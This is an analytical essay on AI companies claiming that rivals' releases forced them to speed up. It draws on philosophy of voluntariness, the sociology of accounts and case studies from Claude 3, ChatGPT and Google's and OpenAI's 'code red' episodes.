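# Claims of being forced to respond to rivals in the AI race

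## The frontier, releases and the effect-based definition

AI companies often explain a decision to move faster by pointing to a competitor, and governments do the same with other governments. In a typical invented case, lab A releases a new model, a trained AI system of the kind behind a chatbot. Three weeks later lab B launches its own, earlier than its customers expected, and B's chief executive tells a reporter that A forced B to launch early. A claim of forced response is a statement, like this one, that a rival's action left the speaker no acceptable alternative to speeding up or relaxing a safeguard.

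Whether the remark is true matters as much to A as to B. Suppose A had told its staff and investors that it would not speed up the race. A broke that promise if its release caused B to launch earlier, but probably didn't if B would have launched that week anyway.

### Training, release and compute

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not. A developer usually finishes training a model months before releasing it, so the best system in the world at any moment may well be one that the public has never used. A frontier developer is a company that trains systems at or near the frontier; in early 2024 most people would have named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

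Developers rarely publish their schedules, so these durations are rough. Developers start a large model with pre-training, in which they run a huge body of text through a network on many thousands of specialised chips and adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. This takes weeks to several months. In post-training, they use human ratings and other feedback to turn the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. This takes weeks or months more. Testing comes next and includes evaluations for dangerous abilities and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Product work and user trials overlap with the testing.

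Release is the quickest step and the easiest to reschedule. A developer can open a model to a few customers, then to paying programmers, then to everyone, and it can shift an announcement by days. Spending on compute (chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity to run them) is the slowest and hardest to reschedule, because a company orders chips many months ahead and a new data centre commonly takes a year or more to plan and build.

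Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives one dated example of the delay between training and release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and was only beginning to deploy it around the time the essay came out, in March 2023. Most of the delay was deliberate, because the company had decided to use the model for safety research first.

When lab B complains that lab A made it speed up, B could mean that it changed its release date, its training schedule or its spending. These changes have different lead times, meaning the time between deciding on a step and completing it. In three weeks, B can bring an announcement forward, drop a round of testing or cut short the user trials, but it can't pre-train a new frontier model, let alone build a data centre. An outsider who sees B change one of the three can therefore infer little about the other two.

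### Two ways to advance the frontier

People who worry about an AI race often ask whether a given release "advanced the frontier", and they use the phrase in two senses.

Under a capability-based definition, a release advances the frontier if the model outperforms those already available to customers. This can be true even if a rival has a stronger model in-house. Under an effect-based definition, a release advances the frontier to the extent that it makes competitors move faster than they would have without it.

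The capability and effect-based definitions can easily give different results. Suppose A's model scores no higher than the one B already sells, but A puts it in a free and pleasant app and a hundred million people sign up within two months. By capability, A has not advanced the frontier. If B and a third lab respond by launching early and doubling their chip orders, A has advanced it a great deal by effect. Conversely, a model might top every test by a small margin when every rival has already fixed its next launch and can't move it. That model would advance the frontier by capability without changing when rivals launch.

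Anyone with access to the two models can apply the capability test within days of a launch, despite some disagreement over which tests count. But it can miss what people were worried about, that one company's launch would make the others hurry by being careless. The effect-based definition addresses that worry directly, though applying it requires knowing how a launch affects rivals, which no benchmark measures.

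### The dispute over Claude 3

The difference seemed to matter little in practice until March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, the largest being Opus.

Anthropic's founders, who included the former OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei, had set the company up to do safety research on frontier systems. *Core views* explains that some serious safety problems might only appear in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. The essay also acknowledges that safety-motivated research might itself accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic described its response as a balancing act. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It had held Claude back in 2022, and was now deploying it because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

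This statement describes past conduct and gives a reason for it, but contains no promise about the next model. The wording is also slippery, since a smaller gap is still a gap. The natural reading is that Claude was still somewhat ahead of what the public could use when Anthropic began to deploy it.

Amodei has since given a blunter reason for the delay. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said on a podcast that Anthropic kept the early Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", and that the decision was commercially very expensive. This is a self-report that flatters the speaker, made more than three years after the event. The 2023 essay does confirm that Anthropic withheld the model, though it emphasizes safety research. Taken at face value, Amodei's reason is purely effect-based, because it concerns what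 rivals would have done next and not how Claude would have scored against other models.

Many people outside Anthropic believed it had made a firmer commitment. The comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the Claude 3 release, record most of the dispute. Critics there cited Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, who came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Others who had followed the company since 2022 remembered a fuller policy, in which Anthropic would train models as strong as anyone's and study them in private, sell only the second-best, and let another company make each public jump before catching up.

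Anthropic's launch announcement placed Opus ahead of its peers on most of the common benchmarks and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The accompanying technical document, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, claimed state-of-the-art results on several tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the release a really big deal because no other model had consistently beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 in the year or more since it came out, though he noted that the scores were Anthropic's own. Two days after the launch, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published a long review, *On Claude 3.0* (Zvi, 2024), in which he found the numbers almost too impressive for a company committed to not pushing the race ahead.

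Even by the capability test, the case was unclear. Opus clearly beat the GPT-4 of March 2023, but whether it beat the best model on sale in March 2024 depended on how the models were compared. Anthropic compared it with an older GPT-4 and acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Zvi put Opus in a similar class to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced, though he allowed that it might be the best model for many practical uses.

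### Riggs's mechanisms

Most of the criticism was simply that the release was "bad for race dynamics". In *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, Logan Riggs (2024) tried to specify what a competitor might do differently. A rival might invest less in evaluations and red-teaming before deploying a model, or it might move resources from alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) to capabilities.

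Riggs considered what would happen if OpenAI released its next model three months earlier because of Claude 3. OpenAI would have to take that time out of pre-training, post-training, testing or product development. Since the new model must beat Claude 3, OpenAI would cut testing or product work rather than training. Riggs did not expect the next model to be catastrophic even so, but he worried that a company used to thin testing might also test a later, dangerous model too little. He also saw that a rushed launch might embarrass the company in public, as Microsoft's erratic "Sydney" chatbot had done in 2023, and that the backlash might lead to more testing of the following model.

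He was less worried about resources being diverted from existing teams, because alignment researchers can't quickly become capabilities researchers and he thought outsiders would hear about it if a company tried to convert them. The diversion of future resources is harder to see. With a longer lead over its rivals, OpenAI might have given more chips and new staff to alignment, and no one would notice that it hadn't.

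Overall, he guessed that Claude 3 probably wouldn't make OpenAI release anything sooner, because it was not far enough ahead to exert much pressure. He thought a model as good as whatever OpenAI planned for early 2025 would have exerted more. He also saw a benefit in Anthropic's position near the front, which he believed had pushed other companies to make safety commitments they would otherwise have skipped.

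Riggs had no inside information, and his probabilities are guesses. His breakdown into mechanisms is still more useful than his verdict, because each mechanism is a claim about one decision inside one company and so could in principle turn out true or false. The breakdown also shows a limit of the effect-based definition, which concerns only pace. A rival can respond to a release by depriving its safety team of resources without launching any earlier. Speeding up and cutting corners often go together, but measuring one won't always detect the other.

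### Was there a commitment, and did Anthropic break it?

Anthropic's defenders gave several answers, and they don't all fit together.

One view was that no commitment had existed. A commenter who worked at Anthropic wrote in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call* that staff had certainly talked about thinking carefully about the timing of releases, but that these were "just general thoughts about strategy". He said he had spoken regularly with senior people before he joined and had never heard of a commitment. On this view, a loose remark had come to be treated as a promise as people repeated it. A critic replied that another member of Anthropic's staff had described the idea as widespread in 2022, and the employee answered that the critic had misdescribed what that person said. Nobody produced a written commitment.

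Distortion through retelling can explain a rumour, but it doesn't easily explain Moskovitz's impression, which critics say he got directly from Amodei. He may have misheard, or mistaken an intention for a pledge. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic could have known about the belief and left it uncorrected because it was useful. That would not be a lie, but it would still be a fault in a company asking people to trust it. This seems the fairest version of the complaint, though the public record does not settle whether it is true.

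Other defenders said that even if some commitment existed, Claude 3 had not broken it. The advance over GPT-4 was small, the argument went, and marketing departments exaggerate. One critic answered that holding an organisation to anything becomes hopeless if its own public statements don't count as evidence, and that Anthropic had gone on running advertisements which called Claude 3 the smartest model on the market. There were also those who thought the whole expectation naive, since a company with hundreds of staff and billions in outside investment was never going to stay second on purpose. (Anthropic's formal policy on when to train and release models has changed since, under pressure that the company itself attributes partly to rivals.)

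The post that started the thread made an effect-based argument instead. If OpenAI alone has the best product, investors expect it to have pricing power and fund it heavily. If several companies have comparable products, investors can't tell who will win, the money is split, and everyone's expected profit falls. A strong Claude might therefore slow OpenAI down. The argument holds only if total investment stays roughly fixed, but a second convincing product may just as easily persuade investors that the market is real and bring in more money for everybody. The post offered no evidence about which would happen.

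Both sides argued about the word "meaningfully" without saying whether it meant capability or the effect on competitors. If it meant capability, the dispute came down to test scores and the choice of which GPT-4 to compare. If it meant the effect on competitors, the scores were close to irrelevant, and the question was whether OpenAI or Google had changed a plan because of Claude 3. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, ten weeks after Claude 3. That timing is equally consistent with OpenAI hurrying the release and with it having planned a May release before Claude 3 existed.

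Only people inside OpenAI could say which, and the same is true of lab B in the invented case. Applying an effect-based definition requires knowing why rivals sped up. Training schedules, chip contracts and the minutes of launch meetings would help, but companies keep them private, so the most accessible evidence is what the rivals say. If that is sufficient, B's chief executive can establish that A advanced the frontier by telling a reporter that A forced B to act.

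## What a claim of being forced to respond asserts

When lab B's chief executive tells a reporter that lab A's release forced B to speed up, the remark sounds like a single claim, but it makes four assertions:

1. A released its model, and did so before B decided to speed up.
2. Without that release, B would have moved more slowly.
3. B had no acceptable alternative to speeding up.
4. A is therefore responsible for B's speeding up.

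A listener can accept one part of the claim without accepting the next. Suppose company A launched on 1 March and company B launched on 22 March, saying that A had forced it to respond. The dates are public, so nobody doubts the trigger, which is the rival's action that B says caused its own. But if B had already decided in January to launch on 22 March, and told nobody outside the company, it would have launched that day whatever A did.

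Suppose that B had really planned to launch in June and moved to March because of A. Then A's release was a but-for cause of the early launch, meaning that B would not have launched early without it. B might still have had a good alternative. If B would have lost one customer in fifty by waiting until June, and had enough money to operate for three years, it launched early because it preferred to keep those customers.

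Suppose instead that waiting would have ruined B, because a lender had agreed to make its next loan only if B had the best-scoring model on sale at the end of March. B had no acceptable alternative, but it doesn't follow that A is responsible. B chose to sign the loan agreement, while A launched a product, as companies do, and may never have heard of the loan.

### What it takes to force a choice

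The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, writing about low-paid work in a free market, gives an account of when a lack of alternatives makes a choice non-voluntary. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, sets out this account before disputing the political conclusions she draws from it. On her account, people choose non-voluntarily if they choose as they do because they believe the alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective, so an alternative that would leave a person without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, but merely finding an option unbearable doesn't make it so. People can still be wrong about the facts, and a worker who takes a dangerous job in the mistaken belief that the only alternative is starvation takes it non-voluntarily.

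The word "because" matters too, since the lack of acceptable alternatives has to be the reason for acting. The four assertions don't quite capture this condition. A worker who knows that the alternative is starvation, but takes a job they would have wanted anyway, was not forced to take it. Suppose that A's release caused B to launch early, and that B would have gone bankrupt by waiting, but that B's chief executive never looked at the accounts and launched early because he couldn't stand seeing A in the headlines. B had no acceptable alternative, but that did not force it to launch, because the chief executive acted out of pride.

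In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to a critic, Olsaretti also argues that we cannot hold people responsible for choices they made because they had no acceptable alternative. If she is right, B's lack of alternatives can relieve B of responsibility without making A responsible, and anyone who wants to blame A needs a further argument about what A did. Another of her critics, Gordon Barnes, imagines a traveller lost in the desert whose only way out is to follow a stranger who knows the route and offers to lead. The traveller has no alternative, but the stranger has done nothing wrong.

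### Reaction, pretext, pre-emption and prediction

Most of companies' responses to each other are ordinary competition, as when a supermarket cuts the price of bread because the one across the road has done so. If B's chief executive had said "A's launch was good, so we brought ours forward", he would have asserted only that A's launch led B to move faster. This is much easier to believe than a claim of force, but people mix the two up because "we had to respond" is a normal way of describing both.

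In a pretext, the company made its decision before the event it cites as the reason. For example, B had always meant to launch on 22 March, and A's release gave it a more flattering explanation for the date or the short testing period. An earlier plan doesn't prove a pretext. B may have planned to launch three weeks after A, whenever A launched, in which case A's release did set the date. Or B's launches may usually run two months late, but this one was on time because A's release alarmed staff into working weekends. A then sped up the launch even though B kept to its schedule. A pretext can also cover only part of a decision. B might have moved the date because of A, but dropped a round of red-teaming because some of its managers had wanted to drop it for months.

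Pre-emption means acting on a rival's expected move before the rival makes it. For example, B hears in February that A will launch in March, and B launches first. On Olsaretti's account, B may have acted non-voluntarily even if the rumour was false and A had nothing to launch, since a mistaken belief about one's options is enough. But B can hardly blame a release that never happened. Pre-emption also makes it difficult to say who started. If A hears about B's preparations and hurries too, each lab can later honestly cite the other as its reason for rushing. When B pre-empts A, the accurate statement is "we expected A to launch", and a listener could then ask how good B's information was.

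The prediction that "someone else will build it anyway" is about the outcome, not about a trigger or the speaker's own pace. If the technology will arrive whatever the speaker does, holding back would achieve nothing. This is hard to reconcile with a claim of forced response. If A's release made B hurry, then A could have slowed B down by waiting, and B can presumably slow others down by waiting too. If restraint changes nothing, A's release probably didn't change much either. An actor can consistently believe both if they think one release speeds rivals up by a few months while the technology is certain to arrive within a decade. But then the prediction no longer shows that restraint is pointless, since a few months may be worth having.

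Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, grants that each company or country may be acting rationally when it carries on because others will. She argues that this is no reason to oppose regulation, because protecting responsible actors from irresponsible competitors is one of the main reasons to have common rules. Her argument works best for companies under a single legislature. She also uses countries as examples, but doesn't say who would make the rules for them.

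### How bad the alternative has to be

Olsaretti's standard is about people and their basic needs. Applying it to a company or a state means deciding what corresponds to food and shelter.

A firm that would lose only some revenue by waiting is clearly not forced to act. Almost every option a business has earns less than its best one, so if a modest loss counted as force, nearly every commercial decision would be forced and the word would be useless.

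The case is harder when the firm would otherwise fail. Bankruptcy is about as bad as a business outcome gets, and many people would say that B had no choice. But most of the people involved would be all right, since staff with experience at an AI lab could probably find other work and the investors knew that they might lose their money. A firm also usually has options between success and collapse, such as selling itself, raising money on worse terms or retreating to a narrower product. The founders of a safety-minded lab might reply that its failure would leave the field to less careful rivals. That may be a serious reason, but it concerns the consequences for the world rather than the firm's survival, and it holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals, including in the launch that it is rushing.

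A state that fears a military disadvantage seems to have the strongest case, since security is the nearest thing a state has to a basic need. Its officials might add that staying behind would be wrong because it would leave citizens undefended. This argument deserves consideration because Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options should affect whether a choice counts as voluntary. However, the facts are much less certain than in the bankruptcy case, since there is only some chance that a rival will gain a new ability, that the ability will matter militarily and that the rival will use it. Officials who honestly expect disaster may be choosing non-voluntarily even if they are mistaken, but in that case it would be more accurate to blame their intelligence estimate than the rival's actions.

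Speeding up also has to help. If the rival speeds up in turn, the state ends up with the same disadvantage and both sides have less time to be careful. Its leaders may have had no good alternative, but they can't justify their choice by saying it avoided the bad outcome.

### The alternatives a claimant must have lacked

For the claim to be true, the claimant must have had no alternative to the specific thing it did, and "speeding up" often covers several decisions, such as launching in March instead of June and cutting red-teaming short. Riggs noted that a hurried lab could save time on product work as well as on testing. B might therefore have had to launch in March but still have been able to run every safety test that A ran, by releasing a plainer app. In that case, A's release could explain the date but not the missing tests.

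B had options between releasing the model in full and simply waiting. It could have opened the model to a few large customers, published early results to show what was coming, or cut the price of its existing model until June. The claim that A forced B implies that B had reason to think none of this would have kept it out of serious trouble.

Joint rules take the longest to arrange. B can't negotiate an agreement with A in three weeks, let alone persuade a legislature to act, and competitors who agree on launch dates may break competition law. So it would be unfair to dismiss a claim about a single launch because B hadn't tried for joint rules first. That objection is fairer against a company that makes the same claim year after year. If it had five years to ask for joint rules and didn't, or lobbied against them, it helped create the lack of alternatives it complains about.

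### Excuses, justifications and stated motives

People seldom say they had no choice unless they expect someone to object to what they did. The sociology paper *Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) calls such remarks accounts, meaning statements that explain unexpected or improper conduct. An account can be an excuse, which admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, or a justification, which accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. In the paper's example, a soldier who has killed gives an excuse if he says that killing is wrong but he was following orders, and a justification if he says that the enemy deserved it.

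B offers an excuse if it says "We cut testing short and wish we hadn't, but A left us no choice," and a justification if it says "We were right to launch early, because customers shouldn't have to depend on A." Scott and Lyman allow that a person can offer both. But the two don't strengthen each other, because if launching early was right, it hardly matters whether A forced B to do it.

*Accounting for organizational misconduct* (1992) sorts explanations for corporate wrongdoing by whether they admit net harm and whether they admit responsibility. Listeners can use this to check what B has conceded. If B says that A forced it to launch early but insists that launching early harmed nobody, it is unclear what B wants to be excused for.

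Scott and Lyman describe several kinds of excuse, and a claim of forced response combines two of them. The speaker says they did not act freely, for instance because they were coerced, and that their conduct was only a response to someone else's. Scott and Lyman call the second excuse scapegoating. The label is harsher than necessary, since people do provoke each other and the excuse can be accurate.

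Whether listeners accept an account depends partly on what they already take for granted. Someone who drinks too much can answer "trouble at home" and people will often stop asking, because everybody knows that trouble at home is a reason to drink. An audience that already believes in the race may accept "we're in a race" in the same way, without asking about B's loan agreement or bank balance. The seriousness of the act also matters. Scott and Lyman observe that people may forgive carelessness that drowned a pet turtle but not the same carelessness when it drowned a baby. A's launch might excuse a buggy app, but B would need a much better excuse for skipping a test of whether its model helps people build weapons.

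Someone else may suggest the excuse to B. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) discusses accounts that one person supplies on behalf of another. It cites research on traffic police in which drivers were likely to offer a justification if the officer remarked that they seemed to be hurrying somewhere important, but tended to deny the offence if the officer simply stated it. A reporter who asks B's chief executive "Did A's launch force your hand?" similarly supplies an excuse that the executive only has to accept.

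In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as the terms in which people interpret their own and each other's conduct, and proposed studying the functions those terms serve in particular situations. "The differing reasons men give for their actions are not themselves without reasons", he wrote. He also thought that listeners take what people say as a sign of what they will do next. When B's chief executive says that A forced B to launch, A may expect B to respond to the next launch too.

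A claim can be true even if the speaker has a reason to make it. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that sociologists, often citing Mills, came to study how people talk about motives and neglected the motives themselves. Similarly, someone could explain well why B's chief executive found it convenient to blame A and still not know whether B would otherwise have launched in June.

### Strategic narratives

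A claim about one launch usually belongs to a longer story. Miskimmon, O'Loughlin and Roselle, in *Forging the World*, define strategic narratives as tools that political actors use to promote their interests, values and aspirations for the international order by managing expectations and changing the terms of discussion. They mainly have states in mind, but companies do the same, so a strategic narrative can be any account of events that an actor tells to shape what others believe and do.

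*Strategic narrative* (Roselle, Miskimmon and O'Loughlin, 2014) divides a narrative into actors, a setting, a conflict or action, and a resolution, adapting a scheme from the literary theorist Kenneth Burke. In B's remark, A is the aggressor and B the reluctant follower, the setting is a race, the action is A's launch, and the resolution is B's early launch. Another speaker could begin the story with B's loan agreement, which would make A a minor character.

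Roselle and colleagues also distinguish narratives about a policy, a nation and the international system, and they argue that narratives at one level affect the others. When American officials argued for sending money to Greece and Turkey in 1947, they contributed to the Cold War narrative of a world split into two hostile camps. Similarly, each company that explains a launch by pointing to a rival could make people a little more likely to think of AI as a race, and so more willing to accept the next such explanation.

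Calling B's story a strategic narrative describes what B uses it for. The story may be true, and B's chief executive may believe it. Roselle and colleagues warn that narratives "cannot be made up out of nothing", because events that people have lived through can defeat even a sophisticated one. A company that wants to persuade people therefore has good reason to tell a true story if it has one.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, similarly acknowledge that talk of an AI race reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing that it aims to lead the world in AI. They also consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. The narrative could do harm even where no race exists,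 because a lab that believes in one may drop its tests to beat a rival that had no launch planned.

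## What companies have said about rivals' releases

OpenAI reportedly rushed to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a rumour about a chatbot from Anthropic, which it wanted to beat to release. If the reporting is right, Anthropic was deliberately keeping that chatbot from the public, which comes close to the case that worried Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Companies have seldom made a full claim that a rival forced them to respond in episodes like this one. More often, an alarmed memo leaks or an executive explains a launch date to reporters, and outsiders have to work out what the rival's action changed.

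### ChatGPT and the rumoured chatbot

According to four people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November.

According to a fuller copy of the investigation in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant" on the company's advanced models of the time, while the co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. Then the rumours reached Altman in mid-November and suddenly, as one of the people put it, "we got to ship this in two weeks".

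This account is more useful than most because it suggests that OpenAI might have waited until March without the rumour, which would mean the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by perhaps three and a half months. But the sources recalled only that officials had considered March, not that they had decided on it, and OpenAI had two separate chat projects and might have launched one of them early for some other reason. The sources were also anonymous and were describing events from more than three years earlier. They spoke when the two companies were competing to go public first. Schulman did not respond to Reuters, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

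OpenAI seems to have changed only ChatGPT's release date. In two weeks, its staff could finish and package an existing model but couldn't train a new frontier one, and GPT-4 still came out in March 2023. Even if the rumour caused the early launch, nothing in the account shows what OpenAI would have lost by waiting, so it doesn't follow that the company had no acceptable alternative. OpenAI publicly introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't mention Anthropic.

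Anthropic had released nothing, so this was pre-emption. Amodei later said Anthropic was holding Claude back partly to avoid an arms race, but rivals can still hear about a private model. If the four people are right, an unreleased chatbot made a competitor move faster, which a definition based only on the effects of releases would miss.

### Google's code red

In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red", and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat. Their evidence, a memo and an audio recording, dates from the time, unlike the recollections about ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from its research department, Trust and Safety (the staff who deal with abuse of its products) and elsewhere to work on developing and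 releasing AI products until a large conference it was expected to host in May.

Riggs thought outsiders would hear if a company tried to turn its alignment researchers into capabilities researchers. Outsiders did hear when Google reassigned Trust and Safety staff, though those staff mostly police products and don't research alignment.

SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) contrasted the alarm inside Google with its executives' public caution about introducing new AI features.

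In January 2023, the *New York Times* followed up with a report that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The newspaper had seen a slide presentation and spoken to two people who knew the plans. Pichai had also brought back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped away from daily work. A blog reposted part of the article as *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023).

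The newspaper also reported from the presentation that Google would accept more risk, "recalibrating" the level it was willing to take in releasing AI. The company had created a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", to push the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It would also find ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews. Google was relaxing a safeguard as well as hurrying, and the public learned of it from the newspaper rather than from Google. Around the same time The Decoder, relaying a Bloomberg report, described the code red as an order to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), within a few months, to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

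Grant and Metz pointed out that Google had worked on chatbots for years, that its chatbot LaMDA could rival ChatGPT, and that its own researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT. Google had commercial reasons to hold back from releasing a chatbot. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also mixed fiction with fact and could produce hate speech, which might have damaged a brand Google had spent decades building. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused Google to develop a chatbot, though it could have caused Google to release one sooner and with less review.

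Pichai has described the episode differently from the leaks. According to the January article, he declared the code red himself. In a March 2023 interview for The New York Times' podcast *Hard Fork*, he said someone else in management had done so, according to the newspaper's *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. The disagreement may only be about who used the phrase, since his denial doesn't cover the reassigned teams or the new review process.

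At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in 2025, Google CEO Sundar Pichai looked back on the launch of ChatGPT. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* quotes him as saying that, contrary to what outsiders felt, he was excited "because I knew the window had shifted". He said Google had been cautious before then because it faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai said the product still had a lot of issues and people would not have been okay with Google putting it out.

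In Pichai's account, ChatGPT made it acceptable for Google to release a chatbot more than it forced Google to, because the public had already embraced one that made things up. He was describing a new option, whereas being forced to act means losing acceptable ones. By 2025 Google was doing well again and Pichai had less reason to sound frightened, so the memo and the recording are better evidence of the mood in December 2022.

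His "few months" also leaves the size of the effect unclear. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, Google would have released a chatbot around spring 2023 anyway, and it released Bard that March. ChatGPT would then have affected Google's product list and reviews much more than when Google released its first chatbot. If he was counting from Bard's release, ChatGPT led Google to release the chatbot a few months earlier.

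### Amodei on who caused the acceleration

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how he thought about Anthropic's contribution to the industry's growth. Patel said one could argue that investment in Anthropic paid for safety work, or that the company was drawing more attention to the whole field.

In his answer, Amodei granted that the costs of Anthropic's presence were "not zero". He thought the company had been relatively responsible, in that "we didn't cause the big acceleration" of late 2022 and early 2023. He didn't name OpenAI or ChatGPT, but he said Google's reaction "might be ten times more important than anything else". Once the ecosystem had changed, he said, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

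The dates suggest that he had ChatGPT in mind as the beginning. Later in the interview he named it as a "starting gun" for Chinese companies, which he believed were trying very aggressively to catch up. But in his answer about Anthropic's share, he gave the most weight to one company's response, which he thought had sped things up more than the trigger itself. His "ten times" was an impression, and he didn't explain how he arrived at it.

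Amodei also stopped short of saying that Anthropic was forced. He described a change others had made and a choice Anthropic then made under the new conditions, which in Scott and Lyman's terms is a justification rather than an excuse. When Patel asked how Anthropic could keep up with companies spending $10 billion on a training run, the first option Amodei gave was to stop trying. If staying on the frontier cost too much, he said, then "we shouldn't do it", and Anthropic would learn what it could from weaker models. He doubted that this would be worth much, and preferred to find a way to stay and accept the trade-offs.

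Amodei also acknowledged smaller effects. He thought the largest driver of acceleration was the growing amount of money going into the field, and Anthropic was raising a lot of it. Asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI, he said that many would have come anyway but that "at the margin, you're bidding things up". Similar reasoning applies to his claim about late 2022. Anthropic released nothing then, so it didn't cause the acceleration by a launch. But if Reuters' sources are right, rumours of its chatbot helped set the date of ChatGPT's release, and so the timing of what followed. Nothing in the interview suggests that Amodei knew this in 2023.

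### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

In mid-November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, a model that led several popular rankings, and put it into its search engine the same day. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a "code red". Goldman, drawing on a report by the technology news site The Information, wrote that Altman ordered staff to put more resources into improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including OpenAI's plans for advertising. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote. He also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal evaluations.

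News outlets then reported that OpenAI had moved up the release date of its next model, GPT-5.2. The company released it on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Reuters reported that the launch followed a code red in which Altman had redirected teams to speed up development in response to Gemini 3.

Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters not to see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. She acknowledged that the code red "helps with the release" but said "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and doesn't "turn around these models in just a week". Executives added that outside testers, including the note-taking company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey, had used the model for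 several weeks.

The lead times support much of this. Nobody could have built GPT-5.2 in the ten days between the memo and the launch, and Altman's memo shows that OpenAI already had internal test results for the model on 1 December. Kahn inferred from the outside testing that OpenAI had finished the model before the memo.

But the memo was a reaction to Gemini 3, which Google had released about three weeks before GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have finished a model before the memo and still have brought its launch forward because of Gemini 3. The "several weeks" of outside testing might have begun shortly before or after Google's launch. If the reports of an earlier date were right, OpenAI most likely planned the model long in advance and then released it somewhat sooner than intended, which would be consistent with everything Simo said.

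The code red also slowed some work. Simo described it as a way to "define priorities", and OpenAI postponed its advertising plans to work on ChatGPT. Any measure of how much Gemini 3 accelerated OpenAI would have to count the delayed projects as well as the hurried ones.

On the day of the launch, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared". This is consistent with his memo, since he could have been badly worried on 1 December and relieved by 11 December. But it suggests that OpenAI acted on too gloomy a forecast of how many users it would lose. If OpenAI believed on 1 December that it had no acceptable alternative, that belief was partly mistaken.

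### Two launches on one day

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other. Ten days earlier Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman had publicly agreed with him. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) treated the timing as a sign of the companies' heated rivalry.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited the other as its reason. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 performed at the level of its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July. It said it was passing the savings on to customers. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as versions of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for everyday work. It halved the price it was charging programmers for the previous generation in a promotion, and credited technical improvements in running the models.

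Both launches appear to follow existing release patterns. OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, as it had done with GPT-5.6, and Astra had come out earlier that month. Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as the first of a family and promised two more models over the coming weeks. The launches were only a few hours apart, so neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's.

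Either company could still have held a finished model until the other announced, or cut its price that morning after seeing the other's. Companies can change prices faster than release dates, and Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Forlini and Nolan that the two companies were in a price war. The dates may also have coincided by chance.

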